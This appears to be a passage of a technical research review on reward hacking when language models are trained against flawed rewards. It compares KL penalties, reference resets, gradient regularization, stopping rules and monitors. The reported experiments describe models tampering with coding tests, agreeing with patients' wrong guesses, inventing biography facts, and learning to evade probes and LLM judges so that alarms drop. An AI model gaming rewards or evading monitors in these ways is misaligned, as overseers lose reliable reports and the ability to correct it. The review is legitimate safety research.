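With reference resets, the developer periodically makes the current model the new reference, which drops the KL penalty to zero. *GARDO* does this for image generators, and *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) does it for a language model at NVIDIA, both to keep the penalty from blocking further learning.

In theory, resets are a roundabout way of lowering β. If the first round converges, the model reaches the base distribution multiplied by exp(r/β). The second round starts from that model and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After i rounds,

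$$p_i(y) \;\propto\; p_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{i\,r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the reward-tilted distribution with λ = i/β, which a single run with a constant coefficient of β/i would also reach. If β differs between rounds, λ is the sum of the 1/β values, whatever their order.

The three-answer example from the start shows the danger. With β = 4, each round adds 0.25 to λ.

| Rounds | λ | Expected true reward | KL from base model | KL from latest reference |
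|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1.25 | −0.07 | 1.42 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 2 | −3.51 | 5.19 | 0.07 |

Three rounds give the best result, and five leave the model worse than the base model, whose expected true reward is 0.19. The penalty depends only on the last column, which stays below 0.12 throughout, so it doesn't show that the model is getting worse. A falling coefficient with a fixed reference would reach the same bad model, so neither method prevents this outcome if the developer doesn't know when to stop.

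### The test on Reddit summaries

Real training rarely converges, so two procedures with the same theoretical optimum can still produce different models. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summarizing Reddit posts. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a gold reward model replaced human raters. This 8-billion-parameter model labeled about 278,000 pairs of summaries for training the proxy reward models. The researchers then trained four language models against the proxies with a version of GRPO.

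The table shows how often the gold model preferred a trained model's summary to the human-written one.

| Model | Before reward training | Constant penalty | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets gained 8 to 16 percentage points on three models and nothing on the fourth. The constant penalty was a strong baseline, at least for the Pythia models, because the researchers tried six coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08 on the smaller one and four from 0.04 to 0.10 on the larger.

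For Pythia 1B, they also plotted the gold score against the KL divergence from the starting model, and no constant they tried matched resets. They then compared a constant β of 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3, which should reach the same optimum after five rounds. At step 1,200, proxy rewards were similar, but gold reward was much higher with resets. Resets therefore improved the tradeoff rather than just moving to another point on the constant-penalty curve.

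The improvement from resets requires many more gradient steps. Longer rounds gave a better tradeoff, but rounds of 400 steps took too much compute, so most experiments used 200.

Resets did not help direct preference optimization in the same way. Win rates changed by less than two points on all four models. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because the method has no separate reward model to exploit.

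### Lowering β without moving the reference

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets work simply by weakening the penalty. They kept the original reference model and set the coefficient to β/i in round i. If β were 0.3, for example, the coefficients over five rounds would be 0.3, 0.15, 0.10, 0.075 and 0.06. This schedule has the same theoretical optimum as resets in every round.

On Pythia 1B, this schedule clearly beat a constant coefficient but did worse than resets. This is the most direct evidence that loosening a KL penalty can beat a constant one when the reward is flawed. It is compatible with the 2022 finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, because that finding came from runs with constant penalties. But the researchers tested the schedule on only one small model and one task, and did not repeat it on the other three models.

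They attribute the remaining gap to which model the penalty uses as its reference. After a reset, the penalty holds the model near the good region it found in the previous round, whereas a penalty with a falling coefficient holds it near the original model, and does so more and more weakly.

The way software estimates the penalty might also explain part of the gap. GRPO usually uses an estimate called K3, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that placing K3 in the training loss, as is common, gives a biased gradient. If a model makes a token q times as likely as the reference model does, the exact penalty pulls it back with strength log q, while K3 in the loss pulls with strength 1 − 1/q. These strengths are nearly equal at q = 1.1 (0.095 and 0.091) but far apart at q = 20 (3.0 and 0.95).

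A KL penalty is weaker than the theory assumes when its reference is far from the current policy, and nearly exact just after the reference is reset. Ackermann and colleagues put their penalty in the loss, so the falling schedule and the resets may have differed more than the formula implies. An unbiased version would be worth testing, especially since *A Comedy of Estimators* found that it gave better results than using K3 in the loss.

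### Flat optima as an explanation

Ackermann and colleagues think resets work because they lead training to flat optima, where small changes to the model's weights barely affect the expected proxy reward.

Their argument links sharpness to errors in the proxy. Suppose two answers mean nearly the same thing, but one has odd formatting and a much higher proxy score. If true quality changes only gradually with meaning, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. So if a model often produces such pairs, the proxy is inaccurate for that model's answers.

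They turn this into a lower bound on the reward model's excess loss, which measures how much worse it predicts preferences than the true reward would:

$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P(\text{sharp pairs}).$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. A pair is sharp if its two answers are within a distance δ of each other but their proxy scores differ by more than K. L limits how fast the true reward can change with distance, so the true rewards of two such answers differ by at most Lδ. With K = 3 and Lδ = 0.5, the excess loss is at least 0.22 times the share of sharp pairs, or 0.022 if a tenth of the model's pairs are sharp.

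In the Pythia 1B run with resets, the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the objective changes with the weights, spiked at the start of each round as the reward rose. The norm fell substantially only after the reward leveled off, and the sharpness and the reward model's loss fell with it. The next round then began with a more accurate proxy.

This suggests continuing to train after the proxy reward stops rising, which conflicts with stopping as soon as progress slows. But the extra steps help only if they move the model to a flatter region. If the run is already exploiting the reward, they could make the exploitation worse.

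### Penalizing the gradient directly

If flatness is what matters, a developer could aim for it without resets or a schedule. Gradient regularization maximizes

$$J - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2,$$

where J is the expected proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the procedure computes the gradient, takes a tiny step along it and computes the gradient again. On mathematics problems, this raised the time for each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small next to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

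Ackermann and colleagues tested it on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. They also trained models on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, where a small language model judged correctness. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and true accuracy for GSM8K.

| Method | AlpacaFarm 0.5B | AlpacaFarm 1.5B | AlpacaFarm 3B | GSM8K 0.5B | GSM8K 1.5B |
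|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Constant KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

In the GSM8K experiments, the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented tags. The judge's score kept rising while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The gradient norm rose as the exploitation began, which fits the theory.

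Gradient regularization did best in every column, but its strength γ stayed constant during training. The results therefore support changing how the model updates rather than changing the pressure over time. The advantage on GSM8K is also overstated because the researchers did not tune the KL coefficient there.

The AlpacaFarm results weaken the case for resets. Resets beat a constant penalty by half a point on the smallest model and lost by 3.6 points on the largest. The researchers ran the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment three times, with different starting models and reward models. Average win rates were 30.4% with a constant penalty, 30.6% with resets and 32.6% with gradient regularization. Resets won only the run with the most accurate reward model, where there was less to exploit.

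The results may differ from those on the Reddit task because all the AlpacaFarm runs stopped early, based on the win rate during training. If a constant penalty with a good stopping point does as well as resets, much of the benefit of resets may come from making the stopping point matter less. This is only a guess, because the tasks and judges also differed.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has limits. The proof treats outputs as points in a continuous space with normally distributed noise, whereas text consists of separate tokens. It also assumes that true quality changes gradually, but changing one digit can make a correct mathematical answer wrong. Flat regions can also contain bad answers. A judge that overrates long answers everywhere might create a broad, flat optimum at needless length, and gradient regularization could then encourage the exploit.

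### Other comparisons with constant penalties

Xu and colleagues have the best-matched comparison outside this work. Their linearly falling coefficient performed better overall than constants of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005, which cover its whole range. But their penalty pulls the model toward a teacher, so a high coefficient early in training also makes the model imitate the teacher more. The result shows that imitating first and pursuing the reward later helps, but that benefit may have little to do with exploitation.

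The database-query model in *ReToolSQL* scored about two percentage points higher with its three-step schedule than with β at zero throughout. Without a penalty, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed within 40 steps and its accuracy stalled. The schedule slowed this collapse, and the model kept learning past step 100. The comparison didn't include a constant penalty above zero, so a constant β of 0.001 might have worked just as well.

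In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) in effect tested a single reset of the reference model at an ideal moment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics until its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems peaked, then made that version the reference and continued training with constant penalties. Coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline in accuracy. A coefficient of 1 prevented the decline but stopped further improvement. With the base model as the reference, accuracy fell quickly.

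This decline is closer to overfitting than to exploitation, because the reward checked for correct answers and kept rising on the training problems. But it does show that a KL penalty may do little to stop a model from losing variety. If the reference uses four solution methods equally often and the model drops three of them, the divergence is log 4, or 1.39. With a β of 0.1, the penalty for losing most of the variety is only 0.14. Huang and colleagues instead added a correct answer from the reference to each group of training samples and adjusted the objective to match, and accuracy then kept improving.

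Loosening too fast can cause exploitation. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) compares fast and slow decay of the older model copy used in its image-generation method. Fast decay sped up learning but made the KL divergence large and unstable, which usually went with severe reward hacking. A stronger initial KL penalty slowed training but typically produced better-looking images.

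### Increasing pressure gradually in a speech model

The pressure in a speech model can rise through the reward while everything else stays fixed. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, trained a model that turns text into speech and sometimes skips, repeats or mispronounces words. They rewarded token sequences that the original model already considered likely. Their training target was

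$$p^*(y) \;\propto\; p_0(y)^{1/T} = p_0(y)\,\exp\!\big((1/T-1)\log p_0(y)\big).$$

This is a reward tilt with proxy reward log p₀ and λ = 1/T − 1. The researchers lowered the temperature T from 1 to 0.825 during training, so λ rose from 0 to 0.21. The proxy is flawed because every additional token makes a sequence less likely, and models that exploited this produced abruptly shortened speech.

The full method also changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. The rate rose for 20 steps and then gradually declined. To separate the effects of the two changes, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the word error rate on English speech.

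| Training method | Errors in the last three epochs measured |
|---|---|
| Both schedules | 2.27%, 2.17%, 2.16% |
| Constant T = 0.825 | 2.75%, 2.71%, 2.75% |
| Constant learning rate | 5.45%, 3.49%, 2.64% |

Gradually lowering the temperature made the model more accurate, but it doesn't seem to be what prevented exploitation, since training looked more stable with a constant temperature. Exploitation appeared when the researchers either kept the learning rate constant or stretched its schedule from 2,500 to 3,500 steps. For the constant learning rate, the errors in the last row come from epochs before exploitation began. Both changes keep updates large for longer, so the results fit the view that the total amount of optimization matters.

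The only constant temperature in the comparison was 0.825, the strongest setting in the schedule. A constant of 0.9 would have applied less pressure and might have matched the gradual decline. The comparison is weaker evidence for scheduling than the Reddit experiment, where the researchers tuned the constant.

### Schedules that tighten

A developer worried about late exploitation might prefer the opposite schedule, with a loose penalty early and a tight one later. Direct tests of this are hard to find. If every stage trained to convergence against the same reference model, only the last coefficient would matter, so a run that tightened to β = 4 would end at the same model as a run with β = 4 throughout. As with loosening, any benefit would have to come from the path training takes to the final coefficient.

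*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) provides the nearest evidence. Raising a constant KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the same increase made little difference to reward hacking, so the result depends on the setting. *Reward Shaping* also tested passing the reward through S-shaped functions that rise steeply at first and then level off.

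The slope of the standard logistic curve, for example, is 0.25 at a score of 0, 0.105 at 2 and 0.018 at 4. The same improvement in the proxy score therefore adds about 14 times less reward at 4 than at 0. Since training starts near 0, the model learns quickly at first, and further increases in the score add less and less reward. Functions of this shape gave the best win rates. One that rose slowly and then abruptly leveled off did worse early on, and reward hacking appeared later in training.

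This acts like a tightening schedule, but the pressure depends on each answer's score rather than the training step. It also changes the reward itself, so it doesn't show that raising β on a schedule would work.

Whether it is better to loosen or tighten the penalty may depend on where training would lead without one. In the multiplication task from *Wrong the Same Way*, a strong penalty held the exploit share at the base model's level, which helps only if training would otherwise raise it. With a simpler training algorithm, the share ended at 5% when the checker's errors were scattered across problems and at 100% when every problem accepted the same wrong answer, so loosening the penalty would help in the first case but do serious harm in the second.

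### What recent training recipes do

Most training on human preferences still uses a KL penalty, according to Lambert, but developers of reasoning models disagree about whether to keep it. Reasoning models are often rewarded by checking their answers, which leaves fewer flaws to exploit than a learned reward model does. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used open recipe, drops the penalty because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. *iGRPO* (2026) drops it for simplicity, although a coefficient of 0.0001 scored highest in its tests, at 70.23%. The differences between coefficients were small. Ackermann and colleagues report that the open model families GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also omit the penalty, while Kimi K2 keeps it.

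Other developers keep a very small penalty for stability. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without a penalty, and a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. It did not stop reward hacking. The models sometimes left their reasoning blank, and when the researchers added a reward for length, the models padded their answers with extra empty tags. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty's strength by subject, using a weak penalty or none for mathematics, and corrects the bias in the K3 estimator of KL divergence.

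*Scaling Up RL* uses a KL coefficient of 0.0001 and resets the reference model when validation scores fall or stop improving. It argues that dropping the penalty suits raw base models better than models that can already reason coherently, like the one it starts from. After one reset, a coding score that had dropped sharply recovered. Each reset also cleared the optimizer's memory of earlier updates, and several came with new data, new rewards or other changes, so the recovery can't be credited to the new reference alone.

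*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with β = 0.001 and replacing the reference model every 400 steps, which makes 26 rounds. If every round had converged, the result would match a single run with β of about 0.00004. The stated coefficient is therefore a poor guide to how far such a model can move in total.

These recipes mostly adjust the KL penalty to keep training stable or to let it continue. To limit exploitation, *DeepSeek-R1* instead restricted the use of vulnerable rewards. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks and used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, after finding that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

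## Can the right moment to stop be found without the true reward?

Early stopping and adaptive rules both need a sign that exploitation has begun, and a rising proxy reward isn't one. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs an upper bound on how much the proxy and true rewards differ, and HedgeTune needs a sample of true scores. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the gradient norm rose as exploitation began, but it also rose during useful learning.

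Researchers have studied at least four other signals. Some monitors also read an answer token by token as the model writes it, but deciding when to stop training only requires judging the run as a whole.

| Signal | What it measures | When it can warn | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection | Share of answers unlike the starting model's | As unusual answers become common | A specially trained reward model |
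| Repeated outside evaluation | Quality on a separate test | After quality has fallen twice | A trustworthy test, run often |
| Simulated training | Step at which exploits will dominate | Before training | Several small training runs and labeled exploits |
| Monitor on each answer | Signs of exploitation in that answer | From the first answer it flags | A judge model or a classifier |

### Outliers inside a reward model

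*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) looks for answers that a reward model represents in an unusual way. The paper's reward model compresses each answer into a list of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the score from that list. Training favors lists that predict human preferences and penalizes any other information in them.

The researchers compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these lists for answers from the starting model. For a later answer with list s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

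$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu).$$

A deviation counts for more in directions where the starting model's answers vary little. If those answers follow a normal distribution in 128 dimensions, d² averages 128 and exceeds about 168 for only 1% of them. The detector flags answers above that limit and reports the share flagged, which would be about 1% by chance.

Miao and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 labeled an answer as exploitation if it was repetitive, overcautious or off topic. Across 15 datasets, these answers were consistently outliers, while the others stayed close to the starting model's. The flagged share remained low early in training and then rose sharply, so it detects exploitation that is already under way.

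They also used the detector to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B against an ordinary reward model. In GPT-4's evaluation, the resulting model was better than one trained to the end and one trained with a KL penalty. The comparison with the penalty was fair, since they chose its coefficient from eight values between 0.0001 and 1. The exploitation came from the reward model's own flaws, not from a loophole planted for the experiment.

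But the stopping test used only AlpacaFarm and a set of helpfulness prompts, where the KL penalty was a weak baseline. In a separate comparison on the helpfulness prompts, a model trained on the new reward model won 64% of the time against the KL-penalized model and lost 10%. On prompts about harmful requests, it won 35% and lost 28%, so a stopping test on those prompts might have been much closer. The test results are also win rates, which don't show how often the detector would stop a healthy run.

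The method requires this kind of reward model, because outliers in an ordinary one did not reliably correspond to exploits. Like KL divergence, it measures how far answers have moved from the starting model's, not whether the change is harmful, so a new and better style of answer could look unusual, and an exploit the starting model already uses, such as wordiness, could look normal.

### Stopping after two declines

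A more direct approach is to test the model regularly on something other than the proxy. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared hardware. If a model's test score falls twice in a row, the system stops the job, keeps the best saved version and gives the processors to another job.

The results come from a simulator, not from training a language model. In 60% of the simulated reward-training runs, quality peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through and then falls, while in the other 40% it improves to the end. The simulator adds random noise to each test score. With a test after every 15% of the run, the rule stopped 99.3% of exploiting runs. Its false-positive rate was 1.5%, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were exploiting.

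The rule did far better than one that stops when the training loss levels off, which caught only 38.3% of exploiting runs. But the simulator was built on the assumption that the loss has the same shape in healthy and exploiting runs, so the loss could not have been used to distinguish them, and the comparison is not evidence about real training.

The reported false-positive rate of 1.5% is also too low. One competing rule stopped every reward-training run at a fixed point, including the healthy ones, yet its listed false-positive rate is 64.5% rather than 100%. The calculation apparently includes other types of training job, which that rule never stops. Dividing 1.5% by 0.645 gives about 2.3% for healthy reward-training runs.

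Frequent testing matters a great deal:

| Share of the run between tests | Planned computation saved |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24.1% |
| 10% | 14.8% |
| 15% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 0.7% |

Suppose quality peaks 65% of the way through. With tests every 5%, the scores at 70% and 75% can both be declines, so the rule can stop the run at 75%. With tests every 15%, the second decline comes at 90%, so the rule can't stop the run before then. With tests every 30%, only one test comes after the peak, at 90%, so the rule never stops the run.

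Requiring two declines before stopping is a compromise between ending good runs by mistake and missing exploiting ones. About 92 runs in these simulations were exploiting the reward. Stopping after one decline ended 127 runs, so at least 35 of the stops were mistakes. Requiring three declines ended only 57 runs and missed at least a third of the exploiting ones.

Healthy runs may be harder to recognize in practice than in simulation, because many real ones stop improving before training ends. Once quality levels off, scores differ only by noise, and any three in a row have a one in six chance of being in descending order. Over four tests, the chance of two successive declines is 7 in 24, or 29%. Stopping such a run does little damage, since it had little left to gain, but the developer would be wrong to conclude that it was exploiting the reward.

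The rule also assumes that the outside test measures true quality. If the test shares the proxy's flaws, its score will also keep rising during exploitation. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing check is replaying the rule on real training records.

### When exploitation is rare

The 98.3% figure depends on how common exploitation is. Zhang and colleagues tested exploitation rates down to 20%, where the figure fell to 89.1%. If only 5% of runs exploit the reward, then out of 1,000 runs, 50 are exploiting and 950 are healthy. The stated rates imply that the rule would stop nearly all of the 50, along with about 14 healthy runs (0.015 × 950). About 78% of the stopped runs would then be exploiting.

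The same calculation with other error rates gives:

| Detection rate and false-positive rate | Exploiting runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped | Stopped runs that were exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% and 1.5%, as stated | 50 | 14 | 78% |
| 99.3% and 2.3%, as corrected above | 50 | 22 | 69% |
| 88.9% and 7.2%, noise of 0.05 | 44 | 68 | 39% |
| 69.6% and 14.0%, noise of 0.12 | 35 | 133 | 21% |

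In the simulations, exploitation lowers a test score by 0.10 to 0.30, and the noise is the standard deviation of that score. Zhang and colleagues consider noise of up to 0.05 realistic. With noise of 0.05, most stops would be mistakes if only 5% of runs were exploiting the reward.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the developer does next. A healthy run that stops early keeps its best version and loses only later improvements, which may be acceptable if the test catches most of the exploiting runs. Throwing away a reward model because of one alarm would be harder to justify. A second test could help: if it had the stated error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, more than 99% of runs that failed both would be exploiting. A second test that reused the same questions would probably repeat some of the first test's mistakes.

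### Predicting the onset before training

All these signals arrive during the run. SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues used to reorder training scenarios, predicts the onset of exploitation before the run. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the reward.

For each training problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. At each step it draws a batch of answers from these probabilities and then updates them:

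$$S_{t+1} \;\propto\; \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t).$$

Here $S_t$ is the table of probabilities, $B_t$ is the batch of outcomes, and ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry. The α term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, while the β term adds new ones. Both can carry the effect of an exploit on one problem over to others. (In practice, the simulator applies the update to log-odds rather than probabilities.)

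After learning from ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, SimHack predicted the onset for eight new training recipes on a model with 4 billion. Its predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and its predicted ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ranking. Predicting from five real runs of each new recipe gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. A simulator can beat real runs because the onset varies so much between repeats that five runs are a small sample.

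The initial proportion of exploits predicted the onset poorly, and in one case a model that exploited more at first took longer to reach it. Sampling more answers per problem tended to make the onset earlier. Training can only reinforce an exploit after the model has produced it, and more samples make that more likely. If an exploit appears in 1% of answers, the chance that at least one appears for a given problem is 15% with 16 answers and 47% with 64.

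A developer who stops at the predicted median would be too late in about half of all runs. Deng and colleagues also predict the 20th percentile, and stopping there would be safer. But even a perfectly predicted onset is a late point to stop, because half the answers are exploits by then.

SimHack's main limitation is that it needs labeled exploits, so it can predict when a known exploit will spread but can't reveal an unknown one. The tests also used small models and two loopholes planted in coding tasks, and the new recipes drew on the same pool of problems as the runs it learned from. The full set of 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours, or 28 per run, so even a few reference runs require significant compute.

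### Monitors that change the reward

A monitor that checks every answer can be used to adjust the reward during training, as well as to stop the run. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used monitors this way while training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks with deliberate flaws. In the coding task, the model could replace the tests. In the medical task, it earned half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the biography task, detail counted double, which encouraged invented facts.

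The monitor was either a probe on the trained model's activations or a larger language model acting as a judge. One design subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each flagged answer, and another made the penalty proportional to the monitor's score. A third, called screening, left flagged answers out of the update without penalizing them. The researchers ran each design with ten random seeds. In the coding task, they counted a run as failed if exploits outnumbered correct answers or the model's accuracy collapsed.

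| Design in the coding task | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| No monitor, hard problems | 100% |
| No monitor, easier problems | 60% |
| Fixed penalty from the standard judge or probe | Most |
| Proportional probe penalty at double weight | At least 40%, from collapse alone |
| Screening with perfect labels | 40% |
| Probe trained on exploits from the same three seeds | 0 of 3 |

With the standard judge, final accuracy was 12.7%, only slightly above the starting model's. A more capable judge, GLM 5.1, raised it to 19.4%, although the two judges had performed similarly before training. The probe that prevented every failure was trained on unmonitored runs with the same seeds, and doing such runs first would be too expensive for most large training runs.

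Screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs because it removed only successful exploits. Exploit attempts that failed or came with a correct solution stayed in the training data and could still earn reward, so the model kept learning to tamper with the tests.

The rewards in the coding task help explain why the standard penalties did so little. A correct answer earned 3 points, working code earned 0.5, and a flagged answer lost 3. Suppose honest attempts succeed with probability s, and the monitor flags a share R of exploits and a share F of honest attempts. An exploit then earns 3.5 − 3R on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3F. Honesty pays better only if

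$$R - F > 1 - s.$$

Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when exploitation took off, so R − F had to exceed 0.65 for honesty to earn more reward than exploitation. In tests before training, R − F was 0.638 for the standard judge (R = 0.673, F = 0.035) and about 0.41 for the probe (R = 0.51, F = 0.096). On these figures, exploitation earned slightly more than honesty under the judge and much more under the probe, even before the model learned to evade either one.

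Easier problems may also have helped because they raise s in the formula. In the experiments, they delayed exploitation by about 70 steps on average and improved final accuracy by 4 percentage points. Doubling the penalty would halve the required difference to about 0.33, but heavier penalties also gave the model a stronger incentive to learn to avoid the monitor.

Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems and a more sensitive threshold with either a stronger judge or probe screening. In the medical task, the judge version reduced exploitation by 23 percentage points and the probe version by 22, both to about the level of a model trained without the flaw. Performance fell by about one point with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

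For biographies, the improved probe reduced exploitation by only 9 points, while the improved judge reduced it by 86. The model's factual claims were 23% correct before training, 11% after training without a monitor, and 32% after training with the judge. Training without the flaw raised this to 49%, so although the judge stopped the exploitation, it achieved only about a third of the possible improvement in accuracy.

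### When training optimizes the signal

A monitor's accuracy before training only weakly predicts how well it will perform once it affects the reward. Wong and colleagues tested this with artificial monitors, made by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors with the same or higher accuracy. Real monitors make systematic mistakes that the model can learn to exploit during training, whereas random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

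In the first three runs with the standard judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. Accuracy also fell by 30% to 34% for three other judges that weren't used in training. A developer who penalizes exploits with one judge therefore can't assume that another judge provides an independent signal for when to stop.

Probes failed in two stages. The model first learned exploits that the probe missed. Later, after exploitation had become common, the model's activations changed in ways that lowered the probe's score. This change in activations was concentrated near the layer the probe read and barely appeared in a much earlier layer, so a separate probe that never affects the reward might remain useful for longer. Screening prevented the change in activations, but not the exploits that the probe missed from the start.

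A drop in alarms can also be misleading. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to exploit the reward, yet the probe initially flagged about 60% of its answers. As the model's activations changed, the alarms almost disappeared. Someone watching only the alarm rate would have thought that exploitation had fallen sharply.

Miao and colleagues had more success optimizing against their signal by penalizing the outlier distance during training. On harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama 2 answers to those from the same method without the penalty in 39% of comparisons, and preferred the answers without the penalty in 16%. However, training then directly reduces the distance used to calculate the share of outliers, so a low share is no longer good evidence that exploitation is absent.

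Using a signal only to stop a run creates much less pressure, because the model's updates never depend on it. Some pressure returns if developers restart stopped runs until one finishes. Suppose 60% of runs exploit the reward, and the signal misses one in ten of those runs and raises no false alarms. Then 0.06/(0.06 + 0.40), or 13%, of the runs that finish exploit the reward. If every run exploits the reward, as in the hard coding task without a monitor, developers keep restarting until the signal misses one.

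### Sudden and gradual onset

In Wong and colleagues' coding task, exploitation was rare at first but became the dominant behavior within a run. In the medical task, the model already exploited the reward before training and did so more as training continued. The two tasks therefore need different stopping rules.

A rule that waits for two declines may be too slow if exploitation starts suddenly. In a run of 400 steps, testing after every 15% of the run means testing every 60 steps, so the second decline can come almost 120 steps after the peak.

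Checking every batch with a monitor would be faster, and individual mistakes matter less when the batch is large. Wong and colleagues trained on 256 answers per step. At the standard judge's initial error rates, it would flag about 9 answers in a batch without exploits, with a standard deviation of 3 if the errors were independent, and about 25 in a batch where 10% of the answers were exploits. One batch could reveal the change while most answers were still honest, provided the judge had not become part of the reward. Answers to the same problem probably share errors, so a practical stopping rule would need a wider margin.

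A slow decline is easier to miss from one test to the next. If quality falls by 0.01 between tests and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the next score is lower only 64% of the time. Over ten intervals the total decline is 0.10, about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the difference between two scores. A rule that adds up small declines would work better here. Zhang and colleagues mention such methods but chose the two-decline rule because operators can understand it more easily.

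If the starting model already exploits the reward, there may be no onset of exploitation to detect. The developer then has to decide how much exploitation is acceptable, which requires estimating how much it lowers the true reward.

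## When does exploitation occur within reasoning traces and agent runs?

A schedule that varies optimization pressure over tokens or turns limits exploitation only if exploitation occurs at predictable points. If those points differ between models or tasks, reducing the pressure at a fixed step protects only some runs.

### Activation signals during a chain of thought

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tracked signs of exploitation inside three small language models as they reasoned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-7B on six data mixtures, in which 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the examples came from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit flawed scoring rules on otherwise harmless tasks. The remaining examples were ordinary instructions and answers.

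Their monitor reads the activations in each model's last four layers. A sparse autoencoder breaks these into features, and a linear classifier uses the features to estimate the probability of reward hacking at each token. They trained the monitor only on the 0% and 100% versions of each model, then applied it to the mixtures in between.

The models wrote chains of thought (the reasoning before an answer) of about 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens. The researchers averaged the monitor's probabilities over 64-token bins. The longest traces fill eight bins and the shortest only one, so most of the information about timing comes from the longer traces.

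| Model | Signal during the chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | High early, then gradually falls |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rises strongly toward the end |
| Falcon3-7B, 5% or 10% reward-hacking data | Rises late |
| Falcon3-7B, higher proportions | More even throughout |

Each model kept its pattern across different lengths of reasoning, so the timing looks stable enough to design a schedule for a single model. But a schedule that lowers risk for one model could raise it for another. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of one model's exploitation risk falls in successive quarters of its reasoning, and the order is reversed for another model. A schedule that applies 1.5 times the usual pressure in the first half and 0.5 times in the second has the same total pressure as a constant schedule. If risk grows in proportion to pressure, this schedule raises the first model's risk by 20% and lowers the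 second's by 20%. A developer would have to measure each model separately, and Falcon's results suggest measuring again after every round of fine-tuning.

### Why the signal is not the exploit

The classifier learned to recognize which version of a model produced an activation, so every token from the fully reward-hacking version counted as a positive example, including tokens that came before any exploit. A peak in the signal may therefore only mark where the two versions are easiest to tell apart. If the reward-hacking version tended to open with a distinctive phrase, the signal would be high early even if the exploit came in the last sentence.

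Wilhelm and colleagues checked the monitor against GPT-4o's judgments of finished answers. When the models answered without reasoning first, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.76 and 1 (a perfect score). This supports using the monitor to identify exploiting answers, but it provides little evidence about timing, because GPT-4o judged each answer as a whole and did not mark where the exploit began.

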